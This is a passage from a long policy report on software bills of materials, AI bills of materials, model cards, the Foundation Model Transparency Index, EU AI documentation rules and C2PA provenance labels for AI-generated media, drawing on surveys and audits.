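Suppose a hospital uses 300 software products from 300 vendors, and researchers announce a serious flaw in version 2.3 of a library that opens image files. Thirty of the products contain that version, but the hospital doesn't know which. Without software bills of materials (SBOMs), it has to ask all 300 vendors and wait for their answers. With a complete SBOM for every product, it can find the 30 in one search and rule out the other 270.

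Partial coverage is much less useful. Suppose 60 per cent of the vendors supply SBOMs, and each list that should mention the library has an 80 per cent chance of doing so. The search finds about 14 of the 30 affected products. It can't clear any of the other 286, because 120 have no list and 166 have a list that may omit the library. The hospital can fix 14 products sooner, but it still has to ask nearly every vendor. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance from the US government's cybersecurity agency, therefore recommends lists complete enough for a buyer to conclude that a product is unaffected by a new flaw if the flawed component isn't listed.

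The search also depends on common identifiers, such as the package URL, which combines a package's source, name and version. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) reports that a public database returned two known flaws for version 77.0.3 of setuptools, a Python library, but six when the request gave no version. *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) describes a JavaScript project in which two tools listed a component as "react-dom" and a third listed it under its real name, "@hot-loader/react-dom". A buyer who searched for the real name would miss the component in two of the three lists.

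Finally, the buyer needs software and staff to store the lists, replace them after each update and compare them with new reports of flaws. A match does not prove that a product is vulnerable, because the product may never run the flawed part of a library. Vendors can issue a separate machine-readable advisory stating whether the flaw affects their product.

SBOMs are therefore two-sided, like signed email, but they are more useful to the first adopter. A vendor needs to know which of its products contain a flawed library, so its lists help it even if no customer asks for them.

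### What the rules require

In May 2021 President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 to improve the security of software that the US government buys. The order led to a first set of "minimum elements" for SBOMs that July. FOSSA's *CISA Releases 2026 Minimum SBOM Elements* lists the seven required fields: supplier, component name, version, other identifiers, dependency relationships, and the SBOM's author and creation time.

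CISA and 17 partner agencies replaced these elements in July 2026. The new version adds a cryptographic fingerprint and a licence for each component, a signature from the SBOM's author, and details of how the author made the list. It also calls for listing every component, including those inside other components, whereas the 2021 version called for only the top level. But it is guidance, and CISA states that it creates no new requirements.

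The White House budget office (OMB) issued purchasing memos in 2022 and 2023 that directed agencies to obtain attestations from their software vendors, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026). In an attestation, a vendor stated that it had followed government guidance on secure development. OMB withdrew both memos on 23 January 2026 and left each agency to set its own requirements, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). The withdrawal therefore ended a general duty to supply attestations, not software bills of materials.

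Individual agencies and programmes can still ask for SBOMs. Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (October 2025) advised companies interested in Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence system, that they would need to prepare detailed bills of materials covering their whole supply chain.

The rule for medical devices is firmer. Since 2023, US law has required manufacturers to include an SBOM when they apply to sell a new device that contains software and can connect to the internet.

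The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, reaches much further. It covers nearly all products with digital elements on the EU market and applies in full from December 2027. According to *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, manufacturers must create an SBOM for each product in a common machine-readable format, keep it up to date and use it in handling flaws. The SBOM must cover at least the top-level components.

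| Rule | What it requires in December 2026 | Who must receive the SBOM |
|---|---|---|
| US minimum elements | Nothing by themselves | Nobody |
| US federal purchasing | Whatever each agency decides | The agency, if it asks |
| US medical devices | An SBOM with each application for a connected device | The Food and Drug Administration |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | An SBOM for every covered product, from December 2027 | Regulators, on request |

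Under the two binding rules in the table, SBOMs go to regulators. The EU law doesn't require manufacturers to publish them, so the hospital might never see them. Even if it did, a list that met the legal minimum could omit the image library if the library sat inside another component. Following the US guidance would fill that gap, but it is voluntary.

### More lists, but few in public

The number of published SBOMs rose sharply from almost nothing after the 2021 order. In *Software Bills of Materials in Maven Central*, Gamage, Gonzalez Fernandez and colleagues (2025) searched about 1.4 million releases, a tenth of all those in Maven Central, a large public registry of Java packages. They found that 7,290 of them, or 0.5 per cent, came with an SBOM. The number rose from 17 in 2021 to 1,384 in 2022, 2,575 in 2023 and 3,306 in the first eight months of 2024. Even in 2024, just under 2 per cent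 of the sampled releases had one.

Gamage and colleagues think the order probably had a significant influence. The timing fits, since tools for making SBOMs had existed since 2014 without much effect. But in December 2021 a severe flaw in Log4j, a very widely used Java library, also became public, and companies everywhere had to work out which of their products contained it. That gave Java developers good reason to take an interest in SBOMs, whatever the government did. Cheap tools must have helped too, because a single free plug-in generated 96 per cent of the SBOMs in the sample.

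SBOMs are just as rare on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Novikov, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub*, searched the code and latest releases of 26,823 mostly popular projects in April 2025. After excluding files that were only test data or belonged to somebody else's software, they found SBOMs made for security or compliance in 152 projects, or 0.56 per cent.

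Both studies covered public code, much of it written by volunteers who weren't subject to the purchasing rules. A company can share its SBOMs with only its customers or regulators, so these counts are probably far below the number of SBOMs produced.

ENISA's survey suggests that government rules encourage organisations to adopt software bills of materials (SBOMs). Of the 334 organisations that responded at the end of 2025, 78 per cent had started to adopt SBOMs, made up of 44 per cent with a pilot or limited use, 25 per cent with broad adoption and 9 per cent with a mature, automated system. Two years before the Cyber Resilience Act was due to apply in full, 43 per cent said it had significantly accelerated their investment in SBOM tools, and another 29 per cent reported a moderate influence. But the respondents were not typical. About two-thirds were large organisations, more than 80 per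 cent were companies directly affected by the law, and organisations with nothing to report may not have responded.

### Different lists for the same software

The quality of an SBOM depends on the tool that makes it, and popular tools disagree widely. Prado and colleagues ran three of them on 2,050 projects written in JavaScript and 1,276 written in Rust. They compared the results with each project's lockfiles, which record the exact version of every package an installation needs. The table shows the average share of those packages that each tool listed.

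| Tool | JavaScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 99% | 99% |
| Syft | 44% | 100% |
| Trivy | 33% | 84% |

Most of the JavaScript gap comes from packages that programmers use to build and test software but that aren't in the finished product. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages needed to run the software and none of the 4,930 needed only for development. That list suits the hospital, which cares about what it runs, but not someone worried that attackers had tampered with the programmers' tools. The SBOM standards don't specify which packages to include, so lists with and without development packages are both acceptable, and a buyer may not know which kind they have received.

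Other differences are plainly errors. Trivy was meant to leave out development packages but sometimes kept their dependencies. If a project had no lockfile, Syft and Trivy produced an empty SBOM, which a reader could mistake for an inventory of software with no outside components.

Bhuiyan and colleagues tested SBOM tools on 200 randomly chosen popular GitHub projects in each of three languages, using the languages' own tools and lockfiles to establish what each project depended on. Microsoft's SBOM tool found 98 per cent of the components in Java projects, and GitHub's built-in generator found 87 per cent in JavaScript. In Python, the best tool found only 66 per cent, and on average fewer than half of the entries in its lists were correct.

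SBOM tools miss some software because somebody installed it by hand. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 3,500 container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Just over half of the images included software installed by hand, and leading SBOM tools missed between 30 and 70 per cent of these installations. The paper also cites a comparison in which nine scanners found between 17 and 332 vulnerable components in the same application.

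Changing the file format of a software bill of materials can alter its contents. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found that three tools that support both could give contradictory information about the same project in the two formats.

The Python results, published in July 2026, show that SBOM data isn't accurate in general, though it may be for some languages. CISA's guidance from the same month is more optimistic. The 2021 guidance asked buyers to tolerate mistakes because SBOMs were new. CISA dropped this request in 2026 on the grounds that tools have improved so much that "recipients can expect SBOM data to be accurate".

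The tools also leave out required information. None of GitHub's SBOMs for 10,000 projects met the 2021 minimum elements, because they all lacked the supplier's name. None of the three tools that Prado and colleagues tested filled in that field either. This is probably less serious than it sounds, since the hospital could still search for a library by name and version. So checking whether an SBOM has every required field is a poor way to judge whether it is useful.

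### Few buyers use them

Companies are much further along in producing SBOMs than in using them. *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (Williams and Migues, 2025) reports interviews with 61 people at nine companies in 2022 and 2023. All nine were working to secure their software supply chains or to comply with the 2021 order. Each company received a score for each of 73 security tasks, from 0 (not started) to 1 (finished) in steps of 0.25. Automated security scanning averaged 0.97, delivering SBOMs averaged 0.19, and using other companies' SBOMs averaged 0.03, which tied for the lowest. That is the average if one company is trying something out and the other eight are doing nothing.

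The interviews covered only nine companies and are now several years old, but ENISA's much larger survey found a similar gap. Of its respondents, 39 per cent never receive SBOMs for the off-the-shelf software they buy, another 39 per cent rarely do, and 2 per cent always do. Asked about the gap between generating and using SBOMs, 44 per cent called theirs moderate, 23 per cent called it significant, and 7 per cent had closed it.

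Buyers are partly responsible for this. Only 10 per cent of the organisations required SBOMs in their contracts with suppliers, and only 5 per cent said their purchasing teams used them. Many respondents didn't know whether or how their organisation used SBOMs.

Among those who tried to use SBOMs, 58 per cent had considerable or extreme difficulty matching components to known flaws, and 45 per cent reported that no more than a quarter of their suppliers provided adequate lists. These problems discourage buyers from investing in software to read SBOMs, which gives suppliers little reason to improve them. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) argues that customers outside the software business often don't know what to do with an SBOM.

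### Are mandates worth it?

Supporters of mandates argue that they create a supply of SBOMs and a market for tools, and that use will follow. The evidence supports the claim about supply and tools, which is the side that the rules cover. Companies told ENISA that the EU law had sped up their investment. Prado and colleagues cite a directory that lists more than 280 tools for CycloneDX alone, and a survey in which 64 per cent of SBOM tools could generate the lists.

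Critics argue that the rules produce documents that are filed and not used. In a 2026 memo, OMB called the earlier requirements "unproven and burdensome" and said that they put compliance ahead of real investment in security, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). "Unproven" is fair for SBOMs, because CISA asserts in its guidance that organisations with SBOMs respond to new flaws significantly faster but gives no measurements. A study of how quickly buyers with and without SBOMs fix the next flaw as serious as Log4j would be more useful than another count of SBOM files.

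The description "burdensome" is more doubtful. Steve Lipner, who heads the industry group SAFECode, writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that his organisation didn't find attestation especially burdensome, because a company with a mature security programme already produces the necessary evidence. This may not hold for small suppliers, and it concerns attestation rather than SBOMs. In ENISA's survey, 28 per cent of respondents saw SBOMs mainly as a mandatory burden, and 42 per cent saw them as a defensive necessity.

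The 2026 withdrawal is a poor test of whether SBOM adoption lasts once the pressure eases. It removed the attestation requirement, which had already been weakening. The administration had earlier dropped a plan to write attestation into federal purchasing regulations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). Agencies can still demand SBOMs, and any company that sells digital products in Europe will need them by the end of 2027. If companies in the United States keep producing SBOMs, European law may be the reason.

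*SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* predicts that American developers would keep making SBOMs even without the 2021 order, because they find them useful for tracking their own components. This is only an opinion, but it is plausible, since DNSSEC signing in Norway continued after the discounts for it ended. In ENISA's survey, 74 per cent of organisations had partly or fully automated creating an SBOM for each release.

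Even if suppliers kept producing SBOMs out of habit, the hospital still wouldn't have them. In the adoption model's terms, governments imposed a partial mandate on one side of a two-sided tool. Browsers did the opposite with Certificate Transparency by first building the check and then rejecting certificates that failed it. A government could come closer to this by using SBOMs itself. If an agency searched its suppliers' SBOMs after each serious flaw and asked for corrections when it found errors, suppliers would have a reason to care about accuracy. Requiring vendors to deliver SBOMs to customers would also help, though some would resist revealing what their products contain.

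Clearer standards might be cheaper than either. When ENISA asked where guidance would help most, 31 per cent of respondents chose a definition of a "good enough" SBOM. Prado and colleagues want every component labelled as either needed to run the product or used only by developers, so that buyers can filter the list.

### Bills of materials for AI models

An ordinary SBOM can list the software around an AI model but omits much of what determines how the model behaves. An AI bill of materials would add the training datasets, the base model the developer started from, and the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. It would also give the licence for each of these and a fingerprint of the weights file.

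Suppose someone is found to have planted harmful examples in a popular dataset. A company with complete lists could search for every model trained on that dataset, and for every model built on one of those. But if the developer of a base model keeps its training data secret, nobody who builds on that model can complete their own list.

The formats are ready or nearly ready. *AIBoMGen* (2026) reports that CycloneDX can describe AI components and that SPDX 3.0 has fields for AI. In May 2026, CISA and its G7 partners published minimum elements for AI bills of materials. CISA's general guidance, published two months later, covers AI systems because they are software, but adds no fields for them. It mentions that information from model cards, which developers write to describe their models, might also be useful.

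Uptake appears to be low. *AIBoMGen* describes adoption as limited and attributes this to a lack of awareness, immature tools and the manual work of keeping the lists current. None of the 336 SPDX files that Novikov and colleagues collected in April 2025 used version 3.0, which has the AI fields. Most of those files described ordinary software, so this is weak evidence about AI developers, but it shows that a new version of a format can spread slowly even among people who already publish SBOMs.

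AI bills of materials will also be harder to check. A buyer can scan a conventional program for components missing from its SBOM, although scanners are imperfect. Nobody can reliably recover a full list of training datasets from a model's weights, so the buyer has to trust the developer's list. A fingerprint confirms that the buyer has the right file, but not that the list is accurate. A record that the training system creates automatically would be harder to fake than one that somebody writes afterwards, but *AIBoMGen* notes that most mainstream training platforms prioritise ease of use over verification.

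## What makes AI developers document their models?

A bill of materials lists what went into an AI model. A model card describes the finished model: what it is for, how well it did in tests and where it fails. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed the format after researchers found that commercial face recognition systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. Such flaws had come to light only after the systems were in use. The proposed card is one or two pages long and has nine sections:

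1. Model details, such as the developer, date, version and licence.
2. Intended use, including uses for which the model is unsuitable.
3. Factors that may affect performance, such as a person's age or the type of camera.
4. Metrics, meaning how the developer measures performance.
5. Evaluation data, the datasets behind the test results.
6. Training data, in as much detail as the developer can reveal.
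7. Quantitative analyses, which give results for each group of people and for combinations of groups.
8. Ethical considerations.
9. Caveats and recommendations.

Separate results for each group matter because an average can hide poor results for one of them. A model that is right 98 per cent of the time for nine-tenths of its users and 68 per cent of the time for the rest is right 95 per cent of the time overall.

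### What a single card is worth

A model card can help its publisher even if no other developer writes one. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that developers have a reason to publish cards because customers can then see which models suit their purposes. But customers can compare models only if many developers publish cards, preferably with results from the same tests.

Suppose a school is choosing among five models that mark essays. One developer reports that its model marks pupils who are still learning English too harshly, and the other four publish nothing. The school can't tell whether the other models are better, just as bad or untested. It may well choose one of them, and the first developer would then lose a sale because it was honest. If all five developers reported results from the same test, the school could pick the best model, and a missing result would look suspicious.

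Instructions and good test scores therefore help sell a model from the start, while admitting weaknesses is risky until competitors do it too. If this is right, model cards should include instructions and test scores much more often than weaknesses.

### The default on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes how the site displays the README file from each model's folder on the model's page, under the title "Model Card". Developers on GitHub and similar sites already write README files to introduce their software, so the card fits an existing habit, and visitors know where to look for it. Hugging Face also offers guidelines and a tool for writing cards, but developers can upload a model without one.

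*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. Fewer than half (32,111) had a model card, but these models accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. The table shows how many cards included each of five sections.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
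| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The researchers detected sections by searching for keywords, so a section could count even if it contained little useful information. The journal version, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*, adds that only a fifth of the top 100 cards had every recommended section. The share of cards that discussed limitations also fell between 2020 and 2022, so wider use of the format had not made it normal to disclose them.

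Only 639 cards had a section on environmental impact, and 542 of those used text from tools that train a model and write part of its card automatically. Other sections might spread the same way, as HTTPS did when hosting companies switched it on for their customers. But a section on a model's weaknesses would be harder to automate, because someone has to look for them, whereas training software already has the data to estimate emissions.

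*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 Hugging Face model cards and found that over 90 per cent covered evaluation metrics, architecture and computing requirements. Fewer than 20 per cent gave details on interpretability, meaning how someone could understand why the model produces its answers. The figure for evaluation is about six times the 2022 figure, but the two studies used different samples and definitions, so the difference isn't a reliable measure of change.

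### Do cards attract users?

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment, which people sometimes summarise as showing that a good card raises downloads by 29 per cent. They chose 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A co-author who worked at Hugging Face wrote detailed cards for them, which averaged almost 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. The team added 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 in the next. It compared the models' average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models that received no new card.

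Downloads rose by 29.0 per cent in the second batch (95 per cent confidence interval 10.6 to 47.5 per cent), while downloads in the comparison group did not change significantly. In the first and larger batch, downloads rose by 2.2 per cent, less than the 2.4 per cent rise in its comparison group. The simple average across all 42 models is a rise of about 12 per cent.

The comparison group makes this better evidence than a correlation between good cards and high downloads, which could arise because developers take more care over popular models. But a real effect should have appeared in both batches. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving might have hidden it in the first. This explanation isn't very convincing, because the three weeks after the second batch also included Thanksgiving, as did the weeks the team measured for the comparison models.

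The experiment therefore suggests that a detailed card can attract users to some models, but it doesn't establish a reliable effect, let alone one of 29 per cent. It also can't show which part of a card users cared about, or whether they used the models more safely. The journal version moved the experiment to its supplementary material and left it out of the abstract.

Even a small effect on downloads would justify 40 minutes' work for a developer who wants users. Many of the models without cards are probably experiments and student projects whose makers don't mind if nobody downloads them.

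### The long cards of leading developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and some other leading developers publish much longer documents, often called system cards, with their major models. A system card typically covers both the model and the safeguards around it. It may report the results of tests for dangerous abilities and of attempts to make the model misbehave. Its readers include governments, researchers and journalists as well as customers.

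These companies tend to leave out how they trained the model, which is what Hugging Face's users most often include. A volunteer loses little by describing the training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) assessed 13 developers of foundation models, which are large models that others can adapt to many tasks. Twelve published tests of their models' capabilities, and a company gains from publishing impressive scores. But six, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

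Developers that let anyone download their models do not necessarily disclose more about their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the full recipe for its training data.

### A public ranking

The Foundation Model Transparency Index ranks developers to encourage them to disclose more. A team from Stanford and other universities asks 100 yes-or-no questions about each company, such as whether it discloses how much data it used, and gives a point for each "yes". In 2025, 34 questions covered the resources used to build the model, 30 covered the model and its release, and 36 covered its use and effects. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89 per cent of the time. They discussed their disagreements, then let the companies respond, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

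In 2023 the team relied on information that was already public. The next year it asked companies to write their own reports, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions. The table shows the scores of companies that appeared in at least the last two editions.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
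| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

Growing secrecy may explain only part of the fall in the average from 58 to 41. For 2025 the team replaced 55 of the questions, made others stricter and left only nine unchanged. It also added four companies, all of which scored 32 or less. Some companies clearly did become more secretive. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data it trained on.

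IBM and Writer mainly sell to businesses, which may explain their rise. A bank that builds a product on another company's model takes on some of that model's risks, so it has a reason to ask how the developer trained and tested it. The four companies that sold mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for the seven that served both businesses and consumers. This is only suggestive with so few companies, and Amazon, one of the four, scored 39.

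### Why a ranking can lose its force

A ranking puts pressure on companies only if they care about their position, and fewer now seem to. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74 per cent of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, compared with 30 per cent in 2025. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined and received no score.

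The team wrote reports for six important companies that hadn't submitted their own, and these companies scored about half as high on average as those that had. Refusing to submit a report can therefore lower a company's score. But Anthropic, which wrote no report but responded to the team's draft, still came fourth. Wan and colleagues note that the five large companies they scored from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all ranked in the middle. They suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little to gain from a high one.

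Stricter questions make the index more informative, but they may also discourage companies from taking part, because a company's score can fall even if it discloses slightly more than it did last year. The index rewards disclosure, so a company can earn points without providing much useful information. For example, it can sometimes earn a point by stating that it doesn't have a figure and naming the supplier that does.

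The ranking still has some influence. An earlier study of 16 companies that had promised the White House to protect their models from theft found that 11 had published nothing about how they did so. By the end of the 2025 index, 8 of the 13 companies had disclosed their measures, some of them because they were asked for the index. Companies seem willing to answer a specific question when answering puts little burden on them. Unlike Chrome, the index can't stop a company from reaching customers.

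### Late and thin cards

AI companies release models quickly, so documentation could suffer as a deadline approaches. Only four of the 13 companies in the 2025 index (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their model's risks before release and published the results at release. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. OpenAI's system card for o3 had much less detail on how the company enforces its usage rules than the one for GPT-4.

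Haste could explain all of this, but so could a deliberate choice to reveal less. One company declined to take part in the index because its team was too busy to prepare a report, which suggests that documentation gets neglected when staff are short of time. Researchers could check whether deadlines delay cards by recording the dates of each major release and its card. They would also need to know when the company finished its tests, since a card may be late because either the testing or the writing was late.

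### Reasons for withholding information

Developers who withhold information most often cite competition. In the 2025 index, Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 questions by saying the information was proprietary. Google was more specific, arguing that rivals could work out its methods by combining the amount of computing power used in training with other details, such as the model's size.

IBM is a counterexample. It earned all 34 points for disclosing the resources behind its model, and published a cost estimate of $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure depends mostly on how much a company values it. But a $10 million model gives rivals little to copy. OpenAI and Google have spent far more and compete to have the best model, so they may lose more by revealing how they built theirs.

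In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) argues that companies could start by publishing how much computing power they used to train each model, a number they already know. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for greater openness in 2026. Google's objection is strongest when a company publishes several figures together, so it is a weaker reason to withhold this figure alone.

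Developers also commonly cite security as a reason for withholding information. Google warned that details about training data could help attackers plant harmful examples in it. This may justify withholding the exact sources, but hardly the total amount of data or the mix of languages. Google and Anthropic both described their protections against theft in enough detail to earn the point, although they cited security or secrecy as reasons for withholding other information.

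Documenting a model can create legal risk. Anthropic settled a copyright case for $1.5 billion in 2025, and a developer that lists its training data may give evidence to future plaintiffs. Wan and colleagues add that injured customers could use a published risk test in court. By contrast, all 13 companies published their terms of use, which help protect them from liability. Persuasion is unlikely to overcome this, because a lawyer can reasonably advise a company to stay silent for as long as its rivals do.

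### The EU's documentation form

European law now makes some documentation mandatory. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, roughly its term for foundation models, to keep technical documentation up to date. They must provide it to regulators and to companies that build products on their models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*. They must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

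A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, includes a standard form for the documentation. According to The Decoder, the form covers a model's architecture, training methods, data sources and energy use. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which introduced the form, marked whether each item was meant for companies that build on the model, the EU's AI Office or national authorities. This partly addresses a complaint in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026), which says companies should decide whom a disclosure is for and what decisions it should inform.

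The EU code's documentation form could make models much easier to compare, but mainly for the AI Office, which can ask every developer for the same items. The code only encourages its signatories to consider publishing the documentation, whereas US state laws require some large developers to publish their safety plans. A school that bought a finished marking program built on one of these models would not receive the EU documentation, which would go to the program's maker.

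Seven of the 13 companies in the index had signed the whole code by the end of 2025, and xAI had signed part of it. Meta, DeepSeek and three others had signed none of it, but they must still obey the law if they offer their models in Europe. Signatories scored 11 points more than the rest on average. The code probably didn't cause this gap, because it appeared midway through work on the 2025 index, and Wan and colleagues think it had not yet affected how much companies disclosed. They expect the compulsory data summaries to raise future scores. One of them, Rishi Bommasani, helped write the code.

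The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

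Companies that build on a model can also complain to the AI Office if its documentation is inadequate, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). These complaints could matter as much as the fines, because the companies that receive the documentation are the most likely to notice what is missing. Buyers of ordinary software rarely have a similar way to get a bad bill of materials corrected. But a small company that depends on one developer's model may hesitate to report that developer.

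## Can labels on AI-generated media spread when every platform must preserve them?

A company that builds on an AI model can ask the developer for documentation, but someone who sees an AI-generated image on social media usually doesn't know who made it. A label reaches that person only if every program and website the image passes through preserves it. AI companies attach these labels as signed records stored with the image and as watermarks hidden in it.

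### Records and watermarks

An industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains the main standard for signed records, which apps show to users as "Content Credentials". They work as follows:

1. When an AI system generates an image, it writes a record of which tool made the image, when, and that AI was involved.
2. It computes a fingerprint of the image and adds this to the record.
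3. It signs the record with the company's secret key, attaches a certificate that identifies the company, and stores everything in the image file.
4. If someone edits the image, software that supports the standard adds the changes and a new fingerprint, then signs the result.
5. Software that displays the image recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signatures.

If someone alters the image without updating the record, the fingerprints won't match. But anyone can delete the whole record, which leaves an ordinary image file. C2PA acknowledges this in its explainer, according to the news site TechInformed.

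A watermark is harder to separate from an image than an attached record is. The generator slightly changes many pixels in a pattern that people can't see, and a detector built to find that pattern estimates whether it is present. Google's SynthID works this way. The watermark can survive when a website discards everything except the picture, but it holds little information, and often only the company that added it can read it.

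The durability of watermarks is disputed. Google designed SynthID to withstand cropping and compression, but California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) warns that screenshots, compression and image editors can remove watermarks relatively easily. Watermarks can also help recover signed records. If a website deletes a file's signed record, software can use the watermark to find a copy of that record stored elsewhere.

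### One image, five links

Suppose somebody generates a picture of a flooded bridge, crops it and publishes it on a website. A reader then posts it on social media. The table shows who has to act for a label to reach the people who see that post.

| Link | Who must act | What they must do | What they gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | The AI company | Add a record, a watermark or both | Compliance with the law, though some customers would prefer an unmarked image |
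| Editing | The maker of the editing software | Update and sign the record | A feature for professionals who want to prove how they made their work |
| Publishing | The website's owner | Sign the resized copies | Evidence that the site disclosed its use of AI |
| Upload | The social media platform | Keep the record when it compresses the image | Very little |
| Display | The same platform | Read the record and show a label | Perhaps more trust, but perhaps less interest in the post |

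Keeping a label on an image when a website publishes it takes several steps. *Drupal and C2PA* (Pagano, 2026) describes three add-ons that do this in Drupal, a program for running websites. The first reads the signature on the uploaded image and suggests how to classify it. The second records the editor's choice and writes a visible label. The third signs the published copies and includes the editor's choice in the signed data. Pagano notes that European law requires only the visible label from a publisher, so the new signature is extra evidence.

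Viewers get most of the benefit and do none of the work, which leaves the platforms close to what Ozment and Schechter call "losers".

In the earlier example of a five-link chain, about a third of labels reach the viewer if each link preserves 80 per cent of the labels it receives, and 77 per cent do if each preserves 95 per cent. The benefit of improving one link depends on the others. Raising a single link from 80 to 95 per cent saves about 6 more labels per hundred images if the other four are at 80 per cent, but about 12 if they are at 95. The first platform to make this improvement therefore saves about half as many labels as the last, for the same work.

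### What a missing label means

Suppose 300 of the 1,000 images in a feed are AI-generated, and a third of those still have their labels. Then 200 of the 900 unlabelled images are AI-generated, or about 22 per cent, so a viewer who sees no label has learned little. If 77 per cent of the labels survive, the AI-generated share of unlabelled images falls to about 9 per cent.

If ten of the images are deliberate fakes whose makers removed the labels, all ten stay unlabelled however well the chain works. As honest users' labels spread, these fakes become a slightly larger share of the unlabelled images.

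This resembles Bob's problem with unsigned email. Platforms can't copy Chrome's solution for certificates by rejecting everything without a label, because most genuine photographs don't have labels either.

Labelling genuine content avoids part of the problem because its publisher wants the label to be preserved. The British government announced a trial of Content Credentials on some of its own material in October 2026, in Government Communications' *Content Credentials*. A citizen who checks the record can confirm where a government video came from even if nobody else labels anything. But the platform must still keep the record, and while the government labels only some of its videos, an unlabelled one could be genuine.

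### How many labels get through

In 2025 many image generators did not adequately mark images when they created them. Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) examined 50 widely used systems in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* and found adequate watermarking in 38 per cent and adequate labelling of deepfakes in 8 per cent. These are shares of systems, so the share of images with a mark could be much higher or lower, depending on which systems people use most.

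In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported a test of 516 posts of AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled only 169 of them, or 33 per cent. Pinterest did best with images, at 55 per cent. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others.

TikTok's result makes sense because it controlled every step for those videos. But Google and Meta also own both AI tools and platforms, and they regularly failed to label the output of their own tools. They could have coordinated the two, but evidently didn't make it a priority. Some platforms had already done most of the work needed for labeling. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people behind C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the records but sometimes used them only internally.

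Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14 per cent. Every platform except Instagram had improved, and Google was adding C2PA records more consistently.

The failures depended partly on which tool made the media and which device was used to upload it. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry. All of their failures must therefore have involved Google's or Meta's tools. The chain calculation treats failures as independent, so it is only a rough guide to what happens in practice. It may also overstate how hard the problem is to fix, because fixing a few bad combinations of tool,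 device and platform could preserve many labels at once.

The audits were also an easy test because the content came from three leading companies and the auditors weren't trying to hide its origin. The percentages depend on the mix of tools, so they don't show what share of all AI-generated posts has a label.

Joining the standards group is a poor measure of adoption. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but in March 2026 it did not seem to be adding C2PA records to images and videos from its meta.ai website. TikTok joined the same committee that July (The News International, *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling*, 2026). The next audit will give better evidence of whether joining changed what TikTok's users see.

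### Signed telephone calls

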